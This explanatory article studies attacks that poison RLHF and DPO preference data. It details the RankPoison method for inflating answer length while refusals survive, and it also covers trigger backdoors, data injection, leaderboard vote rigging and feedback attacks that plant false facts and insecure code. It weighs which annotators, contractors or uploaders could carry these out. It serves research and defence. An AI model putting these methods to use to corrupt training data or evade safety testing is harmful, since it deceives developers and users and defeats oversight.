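# Poisoning preference data to change how a language model behaves while its safety training holds

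## How preference training works and what the attacker wants

Preference poisoning is an attack on the data that developers use to tune a chat model. Part of that data records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. An attacker who corrupts some of these records can change what the model learns. The attacker may want the model to produce harmful text. They may also want to change some other behavior and prefer that the model keep refusing dangerous requests as before, because developers have little reason to inspect the data if the model passes its safety tests.

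Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, built an attack of this second sort. They trained one model on a public preference dataset and another in the same way after using a method they call RankPoison to swap 5 percent of the labels. When asked how to make a bomb at home, both models refused, opening with the same sentence and calling the attempt illegal and dangerous. The clean model warned of "serious injury or death" and stopped after 46 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The poisoned model used 127 tokens, adding that the law also forbids possessing the materials and telling others how to use them, that getting caught has severe consequences, and that the user's reputation and prospects would suffer. Nothing in the extra text would help anyone build a bomb. Asked how to hotwire a car, the models refused in 88 and 136 tokens respectively. The researchers selected these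 examples, but they show the kind of change at issue, since a reviewer who checked only whether the model refused would pass all four answers.

### From labels to a trained model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to make OpenAI's InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and Wang and colleagues followed the same outline. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model learns to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this, and Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, on 52,000 examples.

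Preference labels enter at the second stage. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Every ranking breaks down into preference pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine. A reward model, typically the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, then learns to score answers so that its scores agree with the labels. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

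$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "preferred to", $p^*$ is the probability that a person prefers the first answer, $r^*$ is the hidden score assumed to drive people's choices, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, each answer is equally likely to be chosen, and with a gap of 2, the better answer wins 88 percent of the time. Some labels will therefore favor the lower-scoring answer even without an attack, so one odd label is not evidence of one. Consistent with this, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another in 72.6 percent of cases.

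Developers fit the reward model by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $y_w$ the answer marked as preferred and $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the reward model with its adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs. The loss is small when preferred answers score well above rejected ones.

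A label flip swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ in this formula and changes nothing else. If $d$ is the score gap under the original label, training on that label raises $d$ with strength $1-\sigma(d)$, and training on the flipped label lowers it with strength $\sigma(d)$. On a close pair, both strengths are near one half. On a pair that the reward model already ranks confidently in the original order, the original label adds almost nothing, while the flipped label lowers $d$ at nearly full strength. Flipping the label therefore changes the push on $d$ by exactly 1, whatever the gap, so what the reward model learns from a flip depends on how the two texts differ. If the newly preferred answer is longer but otherwise similar to the other, the flip mainly rewards length.

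In the third stage developers train the policy, the language model itself, to score well. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all: the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

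In this expression, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only the prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

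A corrupted label therefore reaches the policy only through the reward model, and researchers disagree about how this affects an attack. Wang and colleagues consider it a weakness of their attack, since they cannot alter the reinforcement learning directly. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, found the reverse using a simpler procedure than PPO. The policy writes 32 answers to each prompt and then trains on the one with the highest score. In most of their experiments, a single round was enough to double the frequency of the text they wanted. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) derives the effect of a flipped label on the reward model's gradient but makes no claim about the policy, because that last step depends on the optimizer, the drift penalty and the kind of policy. That caution seems right, since in one of Wang and colleagues' own comparisons,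 the reward model that most favoured long answers produced the policy with the shortest ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the detour. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, $\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is any reward function, $\pi_r$ is the best policy for it and $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards on the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which nobody could afford to compute, cancels. Putting the policy in place of the reward model in the loss above yields

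$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $s_\theta$ is the score that the policy itself implies: it is high for an answer that the policy makes much likelier than the reference model does. The policy now trains on the preference pairs directly, with the reference model still holding it back. A flipped label acts on the policy with no reward model in between. The setting of $\beta$ matters to the attacker here too: Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that a lower $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, made models easier to poison.

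Some tuning doesn't depend on preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and in its common form scores them by a fixed rule, such as whether a result is correct. This leaves no outside labels for an attacker to corrupt. But the protection comes from the fixed rule, not from GRPO itself. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) successfully attacked a version of GRPO for image generators by poisoning the preference data used to train its reward model.

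### Ways to corrupt a preference pair

The most limited attacker can only flip labels, swapping which answer in a pair is marked as preferred. The text doesn't change, so a search for strange text will find nothing. But the attacker can teach only habits on which the answers in existing pairs differ. In almost any dataset these answers differ in length, but they usually don't differ in whether they praise a particular brand of soft drink.

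The attacker needs data injection for that, which means adding new pairs or rewriting old ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a model that mentions a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. They had another language model rewrite preferred answers to include the name, discarded rewrites more than 1.5 times as long as the original, and added the resulting pairs, between 1 and 5 percent of the dataset, as new entries. The poisoned reward models ranked ordinary pairs as accurately as clean ones did, at about 72 percent, so a routine check of the reward model would not have revealed the poisoning. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, instead edited existing entries, adding a name such as Tesla to the preferred answer with as few changes as possible.

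An attacker can also leave every label correct and tamper with the content. Duan and colleagues distinguish a "label-controlled" attacker, who supplies both the images and the verdict, from a "clean-label" attacker, who only submits image pairs and lets honest annotators judge them. The second attacker alters an image so that it looks ordinary to a person but the reward model's image encoder represents it much like a different, unwanted image. Annotators have good reasons to prefer the altered image, but their correct label teaches the reward model to favor the unwanted kind. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, did something similar to models that answer questions about pictures. They changed pixels imperceptibly in 2 percent of the training data and reached success rates of up to 98 percent on aims such as having the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Both attacks assume that the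 attacker has the weights of the model or encoder. Both also work on images, where small numerical changes can be invisible, whereas an annotator reading text can see a changed word.

An attack can also use a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches the target behaviour on. Such an attack is called a backdoor. Pathmanathan and colleagues build theirs by adding a fixed phrase to the end of a prompt and flipping the label. In their attacks without a trigger, they only flip the label. Adding a phrase requires the ability to edit text, and it leaves a visible mark in the data. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by using the word "How" as their trigger. Many prompts already contained it, so flipping labels was enough to create the backdoor. They used no trigger in the attack behind the two bomb answers, and the model became wordier regardless of the prompt.

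### The attacker's two aims

Wang and colleagues put their goal in words: longer answers, with harmlessness intact. The measures of Fu and colleagues, who subtract a clean model's behaviour from a poisoned model's, suggest how to make this exact. Let $\pi_0$ be the clean model and $\pi_p$ the model that results from the same training after the attacker has altered at most a share $\rho$ of the preference pairs, the poisoning ratio. Let $B(\pi)$ be the average amount of the target behaviour in a model's answers, here their length in tokens, and let $S_1, \dots, S_k$ be the safety measures that a tester uses, for instance the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer. The attacker wants

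$$B(\pi_p) - B(\pi_0) \ge \Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |S_j(\pi_p) - S_j(\pi_0)| \le \varepsilon_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the change the attacker is after and $\varepsilon_j$ is the largest shift in measure $j$ that the tester would overlook. Attacks that aim to break refusals, such as the one in Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), have a safety measure as the quantity to move, whereas here it is the quantity to hold still.

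The size of $\varepsilon_j$ depends on the tester. Suppose a tester gives 1,000 prompts to each of two models, and about 7 percent of the answers are harmful. A difference of less than roughly two percentage points between the models could be sampling error. More prompts shrink that margin. The formula also assumes that the tester has a clean model for comparison. Testers rarely do, because a developer who knew which labels were poisoned would have left them out of training.

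The second condition covers only safety measures. Fu and colleagues define stealth differently, as how little the target behaviour changes when the trigger is absent. That definition isn't useful for an attack without a trigger, which is designed to change everyday behaviour. Anyone who compared token counts before and after could notice the longer answers. The attacker bets that testers look at refusals and harmful text, and that nobody treats longer answers as a sign of tampering.

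### Why length

Wang and colleagues give a commercial and a scientific reason for choosing length. The commercial reason is that providers commonly charge by the token, so a wordier model costs users more. With per-token pricing, the poisoned refusal to answer the bomb question costs 2.8 times as much as the clean one. Longer answers also take more computation, which the provider has to pay for whether or not it can pass the cost on.

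The scientific reason for targeting length is that it seemed to Wang and colleagues "orthogonal" to safety, since a refusal can be long or short, and so can a harmful answer. They wanted to find out whether an attacker could add a goal without giving up harmlessness, so they needed a behaviour that is not itself harmful. Length is also easy to work with because a program can count tokens without judging what they mean. Baumgärtner and colleagues regard their own attack as stronger because controlling what a model says could have much worse consequences than controlling how much it says. That is a fair assessment of the potential damage, but it matters less for Wang and colleagues' question of whether the attacker's two aims are compatible.

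Length and safety are only approximately independent. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on harmlessness labels alone, so "preferred" meant "safer". Their clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in only 41.52 percent of test pairs, and in 42.57 percent on a second dataset, while a model unaffected by length would do so about half the time. The clean labels therefore already lean a little towards short answers, and an attacker who wants long ones has to overcome that.

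## Who could alter the preference labels

To carry out RankPoison, an attacker must be able to swap labels and read the whole dataset to find the labels most worth swapping. Wang and colleagues present the attacker as a dishonest annotator but let that annotator see every pair. They list this among their limitations, call it a worst case, and ask for later work on attackers who see only a small part of the data. How realistic the attack is therefore depends on who can change labels, how many they can change, and what other data they can see.

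### Paid annotators

An annotator can change the label on any pair the employer assigns to them, and normally sees no others. Wang and colleagues argue that even professionals may have reasons to misreport. They cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result in voting theory that under almost any voting rule with three or more options, some voters can gain by misstating their preferences. This establishes a possible motive, but it is not evidence that annotators act on it.

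The workload is a bigger obstacle. Wang and colleagues report a dataset of 330,000 pairs, so their 5 percent comes to 16,500 labels. A later study used a version with 73,907 pairs, 5 percent of which is about 3,700. The Guardian interviewed a rater who worked on Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic. According to the passage reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, and she had to read, check and rate about 500 words per response. At 15 minutes per label and eight hours a day, one person would need 516 working days, or about two years, for 16,500 labels and 116 days for 3,700. The answers in Wang and colleagues' experiment were much shorter. If each pair took a minute, the totals would fall to 34 and 8 days.

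These figures assume that the annotator flips every label they handle. An annotator who wants the model to give longer answers gains nothing by flipping a pair in which the honest label already favours the longer one. If that is true of half the pairs, they must handle twice as many to flip the same number. Each annotator controls a larger share of the data when the team is small. If 40 people divide the labelling equally, as many as Ouyang and colleagues hired, each controls 2.5 percent of the dataset and could corrupt 1.25 percent by flipping half of their pairs. Rankings also help the attacker, because reversing a ranking of nine answers changes 36 pairs at once, and 459 such rankings would supply all 16,500 pairs.

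### Labelling contractors

Many developers buy labels from companies that recruit the annotators. A manager or engineer at such a company may be able to read and edit everything it produces for a client, which comes close to the access that RankPoison assumes. Outsiders can also alter labels by controlling many workers' accounts.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts at Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI. People in low-wage countries rent or buy accounts registered in Europe and North America because these pay more. A man in Kenya told the reporters that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. His claim is unverified, and at least one seller cheated the reporters out of their money. Forty accounts, each labelling full-time at 15 minutes a pair, would produce 16,500 labels in 13 days.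 Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates suspicious accounts. People in this trade commit fraud to earn money, and they have a reason to label acceptably because, according to one worker, poor work gets accounts suspended. But the trade shows that a client may not know who is behind its labels, or that one person is behind many of them.

Careless work is a separate problem from deliberate poisoning. Futurism reported that internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. describe contributors flooding a Scale AI programme for Google with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. Many of the spammers still got paid. In a statement quoted in *AI Management* (2025), Scale AI's spokesperson disputed the story and said that the company removed spam before data reached customers. None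 of the spammers appears to have been trying to steer a model. Careless labels mostly add noise, unless many workers take the same shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer.

The 2026 attack on Mercor was apparently aimed at stealing data. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and that Mercor had confirmed it was among the companies affected. An extortion gang then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data.

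Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Neither report mentions altered labels. Unconfirmed accounts suggested that customers' datasets might have leaked. A thief with a copy of a dataset could see all of the data, as RankPoison requires, but would still have no way to change the original.

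### Public datasets

The publisher of a dataset can see and change all of it, as can anyone who downloads it and uploads an altered copy under a similar name. Wang and colleagues' assumption of such access is realistic for these attackers. A short program could select 16,500 pairs and flip their labels.

Researchers and developers train on preference data they have downloaded. Wang and colleagues, for example, used an open dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. The attacker also doesn't need a private reward model to judge which label flips would damage safety. The attack still worked when Wang and colleagues replaced their private reward model with BeaverDam-7B, a public moderation model.

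The LiteLLM attack is the closest real parallel, since it turned a trusted public download into a way to reach everyone who used it. The analogy is limited because the planted code harvested credentials and defenders removed it within hours of discovering it, while a flipped label looks like any other label and does nothing until someone trains on it. A user could find the flipped label by comparing the altered copy with the original row by row, but only if a clean original exists and the user thinks to look for one.

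### Votes on model-comparison sites

On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, giving each language model a single score, and publishes a ranking. Voters control the prompt and the label but not the answers. They can see the leaderboard and any past votes the site has released.

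Several groups have shown in simulation that voters could rig this ranking. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers to recognise which model had written an answer from the words in it. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95 percent of the time. The simulated attacker then voted only when the target model appeared. Lifting the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to submit 45,000 prompts to get that many chances to vote. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts.

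*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can also promote a target model by voting on prompts that other models answered. Because the scores are fitted together, a vote between two models also shifts the position of a third. The attacker identifies both models and casts whichever vote most helps the target. In experiments using 1.7 million historical votes, hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's ranking. In one demonstration, a model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes had moved it up by one.

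Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simplified the strategy to a rule that needs no such calculation, which is to vote for the target if it is present and otherwise for the worse answer. On a public set of about 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 rigged votes raised the target two or three places. They trace the weakness to the Bradley-Terry model, which in effect ranks candidates by a Borda count. A Borda count gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it, so supporters can help a favourite by voting insincerely about its rivals.

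Rankings can also shift without an attacker. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which a model moved by up to five places when 10 percent of votes were hostile or merely low-quality. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 percent of the votes changed the top of the rankings.

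None of these studies trained a model on the rigged votes, and their numbers don't carry over to preference poisoning. A leaderboard has one score per model, and a few votes can change the order of two models with nearly equal scores, but a reward model has to learn a pattern in text that holds for new answers. On the other hand, rewarding long answers is easier than promoting a particular model, because an attacker can see the length on the screen and doesn't have to work out which model wrote each answer.

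Chatbot Arena's operators release votes that others can use for training. Five percent of the public set used by Fleisig and colleagues would be about 5,000 votes, and 5 percent of the 1.7 million used by Min and colleagues would be 85,000. The operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, and they have added protections such as bot detection and limits on voting rates.

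### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Ordinary users can rate answers too. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's feedback controls as of May 2023. Users could rate an answer thumbs up or down and add a comment. They could also ask for a second answer and say whether it was better, worse or the same, which amounts to labelling a preference pair. OpenAI used feedback on false answers, together with other comparison data, to train reward models for GPT-4. Users see only their own conversations and cannot write the model's answers.

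Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around that last restriction. A user asks the model to flip a coin to choose between two sentences, an ordinary one and one that the attacker wants the model to learn. The user upvotes the response if it gives the attacker's sentence and downvotes it if it gives the ordinary one. The coin matters because a user can't upvote an answer that never comes up, and an upvote changes the model little if it would have given that answer anyway. In a stronger version, the user ends the prompt with the question whose answer the attacker hopes to influence, such as "What is a Wag?" The effect is close to data injection even though the feedback is only a vote, since the user's prompt dictates the text.

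GPT-5 complied and produced the unwanted sentence in 43 percent of trials, and the two open models tested, each with about seven billion parameters, did so in 47 and 68 percent. At GPT-5's rate, a user would need about 465 prompts to collect 200 upvotes, which would take about eight hours at one prompt a minute.

For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained one of the small models, Zephyr-7B-beta, on 2,000 examples of feedback, of which 200 were poisoned. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. They then removed the coin-flip instruction and asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement:

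- The share of answers accepting an invented animal called a wag rose from 5 percent to 51 percent, and to 65 percent when the attack prompt had included the question.
- The share accepting fake financial news, such as a 9 percent fall in the S&P 500, rose from 34 percent to about 81 percent. One hundred poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect, and the share was still 73 percent when the researchers mixed those with 10,000 ordinary ones.
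- On programming questions, the model chose code that skips a security check on web connections 53 percent of the time. When it wrote the code itself, 60 percent of its solutions had the flaw.

Poisoning with false facts worked much less well outside multiple-choice tests. When asked an open question about what a wag was, the model answered from its earlier knowledge, even when 40 percent of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that a new fact has to overcome existing knowledge, whereas the model could already write insecure code. They call the results with DPO comparable, but report only 11 percent for multiple choice and 5 percent for open questions. The insecure code is therefore the most convincing result. It is also the closest to length inflation,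 because both make an existing behavior more common.

Hillel and colleagues checked for effects on other behaviour with TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning. Scores barely changed, falling from 63.2 to 62.9 percent in an experiment where the researchers inserted poisoned answers directly. This rules out broad damage to the model's abilities. But the researchers report no test of refusals or harmful answers, so their work cannot show that safety training survives this kind of poisoning. They also assembled the feedback themselves rather than submitting it through a live service. The attack might be much harder against a provider that filters ratings or collects millions of them. The researchers say they contacted major providers about the attack.

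Feedback from real users can be misleading even when nobody is attacking. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the comments users make in conversation and found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. They found that some users were praising the model for not refusing an improper request. A developer who trained on that praise could accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

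### Attacking with a partial view

An annotator, voter or user sees far less of the preference data than RankPoison requires. This hardly matters for users of a chat service, who write their own prompts and don't need to search through other people's, but annotators have to work with the pairs they are given.

That annotator could still imitate RankPoison. The method scores each pair separately, by the difference in length between the answers and by how strongly a model rates one as safer than the other. The rest of the dataset only determines the cut-offs, which an annotator could estimate from their own share. But they would lack good candidates. An annotator who labels 2.5 percent of 330,000 pairs sees 8,250 of them. If they were as selective as RankPoison and flipped one pair in twenty, they would change about 410 labels, or 0.125 percent of the dataset. At that rate, the total would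 reach 5 percent only if all 40 annotators took part. One annotator could change up to 2.5 percent of the dataset by flipping every pair they labeled, but Wang and colleagues found that less careful selection led to more harmful answers. They did not test an attacker who sees only part of the data, so their main result applies most directly to someone who controls a whole dataset.

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone poisoned a deployed model's preference data. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a developer would have to suspect the labels before finding any poisoning.

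## Choosing which labels to flip, and what happened

An attacker who can change 5 percent of the labels must choose which ones to flip. Flipping any pair in which the shorter answer won would reward length, but in a dataset of safety judgments, the shorter answer often won because it was safer. It may be a two-line refusal that was preferred to a page of harmful instructions, and flipping that label would reward harm as well as length. RankPoison is a procedure for finding pairs where a flip rewards length but does little damage to safety.

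### How RankPoison picks its pairs

Wang and colleagues first keep only the pairs whose preferred answer has fewer tokens than the rejected one ($\mathrm{len}(y_w) < \mathrm{len}(y_l)$).

Next comes what they call the quality filter. It needs a clean reward model $R$, which the attacker trains on the unaltered labels. For each candidate pair, the attacker works out how much a flip would change this model's loss. Let $d = R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)$ be the score gap under the original label. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$ before the flip and $-\log\sigma(-d)$ after it, and the filter score is the size of the difference:

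$$\mathrm{QFS} = \big|-\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\big| = \left|\log\frac{\sigma(-d)}{\sigma(d)}\right| = \left|\log\frac{1+e^{-d}}{1+e^{d}}\right| = \big|\log e^{-d}\big| = |d|$$

The fourth expression follows from the third because $1+e^{-d} = e^{-d}(1+e^{d})$. The calculation therefore only requires scoring both answers and subtracting. The attacker keeps the candidates with the smallest scores, up to a fixed share $a$ of the whole dataset.

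A small filter score means that the clean reward model rates the two texts as about equally safe, so flipping the label reverses little difference in safety. When the gap is large, a flip trains the reward model to rank a much less safe text above the safer one. A flip with a small score can still have a strong effect on training.

The filter ignores the sign of $d$, so it discards some good candidates for flipping. The clean reward model agreed with the labels on just under 70 percent of test pairs, so it sometimes scores the longer answer much higher even though the annotator marked the shorter one as safer. Flipping such a label would make it match the clean model's ranking and also reward length, but the filter discards the pair because the gap is large.

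Finally, the attacker ranks the surviving pairs by length gap, $\mathrm{len}(y_l) - \mathrm{len}(y_w)$, and flips their labels, starting with the largest gap, until the budget, a share $b$ of the dataset, runs out. Wang and colleagues based this step on a claim in a technical report on RLHF that reward models rank answers more accurately when the answers in a pair differ more. The procedure is a heuristic and isn't guaranteed to find the best labels to flip.

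Five invented pairs show how it works. Suppose that the attacker may keep three of them at the filter and flip two.

| Pair | Preferred answer (tokens) | Rejected answer (tokens) | Length gap | Reward difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 160 | 120 | 0.2 | flipped first |
| B | 50 | 220 | 170 | 3.0 | removed by the filter |
| C | 120 | 60 | – | 0.1 | removed by the length check |
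| D | 70 | 90 | 20 | 0.1 | kept but not flipped |
| E | 30 | 130 | 100 | 0.4 | flipped second |

Pair C is ineligible because its preferred answer is already the longer one. Of the other four, B has by far the largest reward difference, so the filter removes it. From A, D and E, the attacker flips A and then E, which have the largest length gaps.

Flipping pair B would teach the length preference more strongly than flipping any other pair. But if the clean reward model ranks B's answers as labeled, it gives the preferred answer a 95 percent chance of winning, and a flip would raise the loss from 0.05 to 3.05. For pair A the chance is 55 percent, and a flip would raise the loss only from 0.60 to 0.80. Without the filter, an attacker would flip A and B, and the average length gap would be 145 tokens instead of 110. With a stricter filter that kept only two pairs, the attacker would have to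 flip A and D, and the average gap would fall to 70 tokens.

In the main experiment, $a$ was 25 percent and $b$ was 5 percent, so the attacker flips one in five of the pairs that the filter keeps. If about half of all pairs pass the length check, the filter removes only about half of those candidates, so it drops the pairs that differ most in safety but keeps many that still differ somewhat.

### The experiment

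The main experiment used LLaMA-7B. The clean and poisoned runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same prompts. Wang and colleagues trained each reward model for two passes over the preference pairs and each policy for one pass of PPO.

The labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which records separately which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a later edition of the dataset, reports a team of more than 28 annotators working with an AI system. Wang and colleagues used only the harmlessness labels, so the filter compares answers on safety alone. Two answers with nearly equal scores may still differ a lot in usefulness.

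A harmlessness label marks the safer of two answers, but both may be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The model classified 82.2 percent of the preferred answers as unsafe and 2.1 percent of the rejected ones as safe, so at least four pairs in five contained two unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues may have used a different edition of the dataset, and another judge might classify some answers differently. Still, the figures suggest a gap in the filter, which uses the difference between two scores and ignores their level. Two harmful answers with similar scores pass as easily as two refusals do, and flipping their label rewards the longer harmful answer.

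For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a simpler attack, Random Flip, which applies the same length check and then picks pairs at random. It is a fairer baseline than ordinary label noise because all its flips also favour a longer answer. In the invented example, Random Flip would choose two pairs from A, B, D and E, and would include B half the time.

The description of Random Flip is slightly ambiguous. The researchers selected "5% of attack candidates", which could mean 5 percent of the pairs that pass the length check rather than 5 percent of the dataset. If so, Random Flip would have changed only about half as many labels as RankPoison, and part of RankPoison's advantage in length would come from the larger number of flips. Equal numbers are more likely, because the paper elsewhere plots both attacks at the same poisoning ratios. The ambiguity matters less for safety, because fewer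 flips should have helped Random Flip there.

### Longer answers, with less harm than random flipping

Wang and colleagues tested the reward models on held-out preference pairs, counting how often each model scored the longer answer higher and how often it scored the safer answer higher. They then had each policy answer a set of test prompts by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time.

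They measured the mean length of the answers and the share of prompts on which the poisoned model wrote more than the clean model did. To assess safety, they scored every answer with the clean reward model and computed a harmfulness ratio with the moderation model BeaverDam-7B. BeaverDam-7B estimates the probability that an answer is harmful in each of 14 categories, and an answer counts as harmful if the highest of these probabilities exceeds 0.5.

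| Measure | Clean | Random Flip | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 57.09% | 73.10% |
| Harmfulness ratio | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% |
| Mean score from the clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |
| Test pairs where the reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.52% | 46.06% | 50.17% |
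| Test pairs where the reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% |

The choice of labels clearly made a difference. RankPoison lengthened the average answer by 22.5 tokens, or 36 percent, more than twice the increase from Random Flip. It also raised the harmfulness ratio less, by 2.5 percentage points (from 7.41 to 9.90 percent) compared with 6.2 for Random Flip. Whether RankPoison's smaller rise still counts as preserved safety depends on how closely a tester looks.

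The clean reward model's scores show the same order. The RankPoison policy's answers scored slightly higher than the clean policy's, at 2.69 against 2.54, and Random Flip's scored lowest. This is surprising because only the clean policy was trained to raise this score, but one pass of PPO probably left it well short of the highest score it could have reached.

The reward models changed less than the policies. After RankPoison, the reward model scored the longer answer higher in 50.17 percent of test pairs. It no longer favoured short answers and did not noticeably favour long ones, yet the policy trained with it wrote over a third more. Random Flip left the reward model's safety accuracy almost unchanged but produced the most harmful policy of the three, while RankPoison lowered the accuracy by a percentage point and produced a less harmful policy. A developer who tested only the reward models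 would have misjudged which attack made the policy more harmful. Wang and colleagues list this mismatch among their unsolved problems.

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare each poisoned answer with the clean model's answer to the same prompt, because separate averages for length and harm do not show whether the same answers met both of the attacker's aims. RankPoison lengthened nearly three quarters of its answers, but GPT-4 judged 47.77 percent of all its answers to be both longer and as harmless. For Random Flip, that figure was 31.89 percent.

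The pattern also held without greedy decoding. Most chat services add some randomness when they generate text, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test by drawing each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. All the models wrote more than they had under greedy decoding. Response length was 72.88 tokens for the clean model, 83.48 for Random Flip and 97.30 for RankPoison, with harmfulness ratios of 7.28, 15.09 and 10.30 percent respectively.

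The tables give one figure per condition and no error bars. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed, and that alone could explain a difference of one or two percentage points in harmfulness. The differences in length are large enough, and recur in enough of the experiments, that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the filter buys and what it costs

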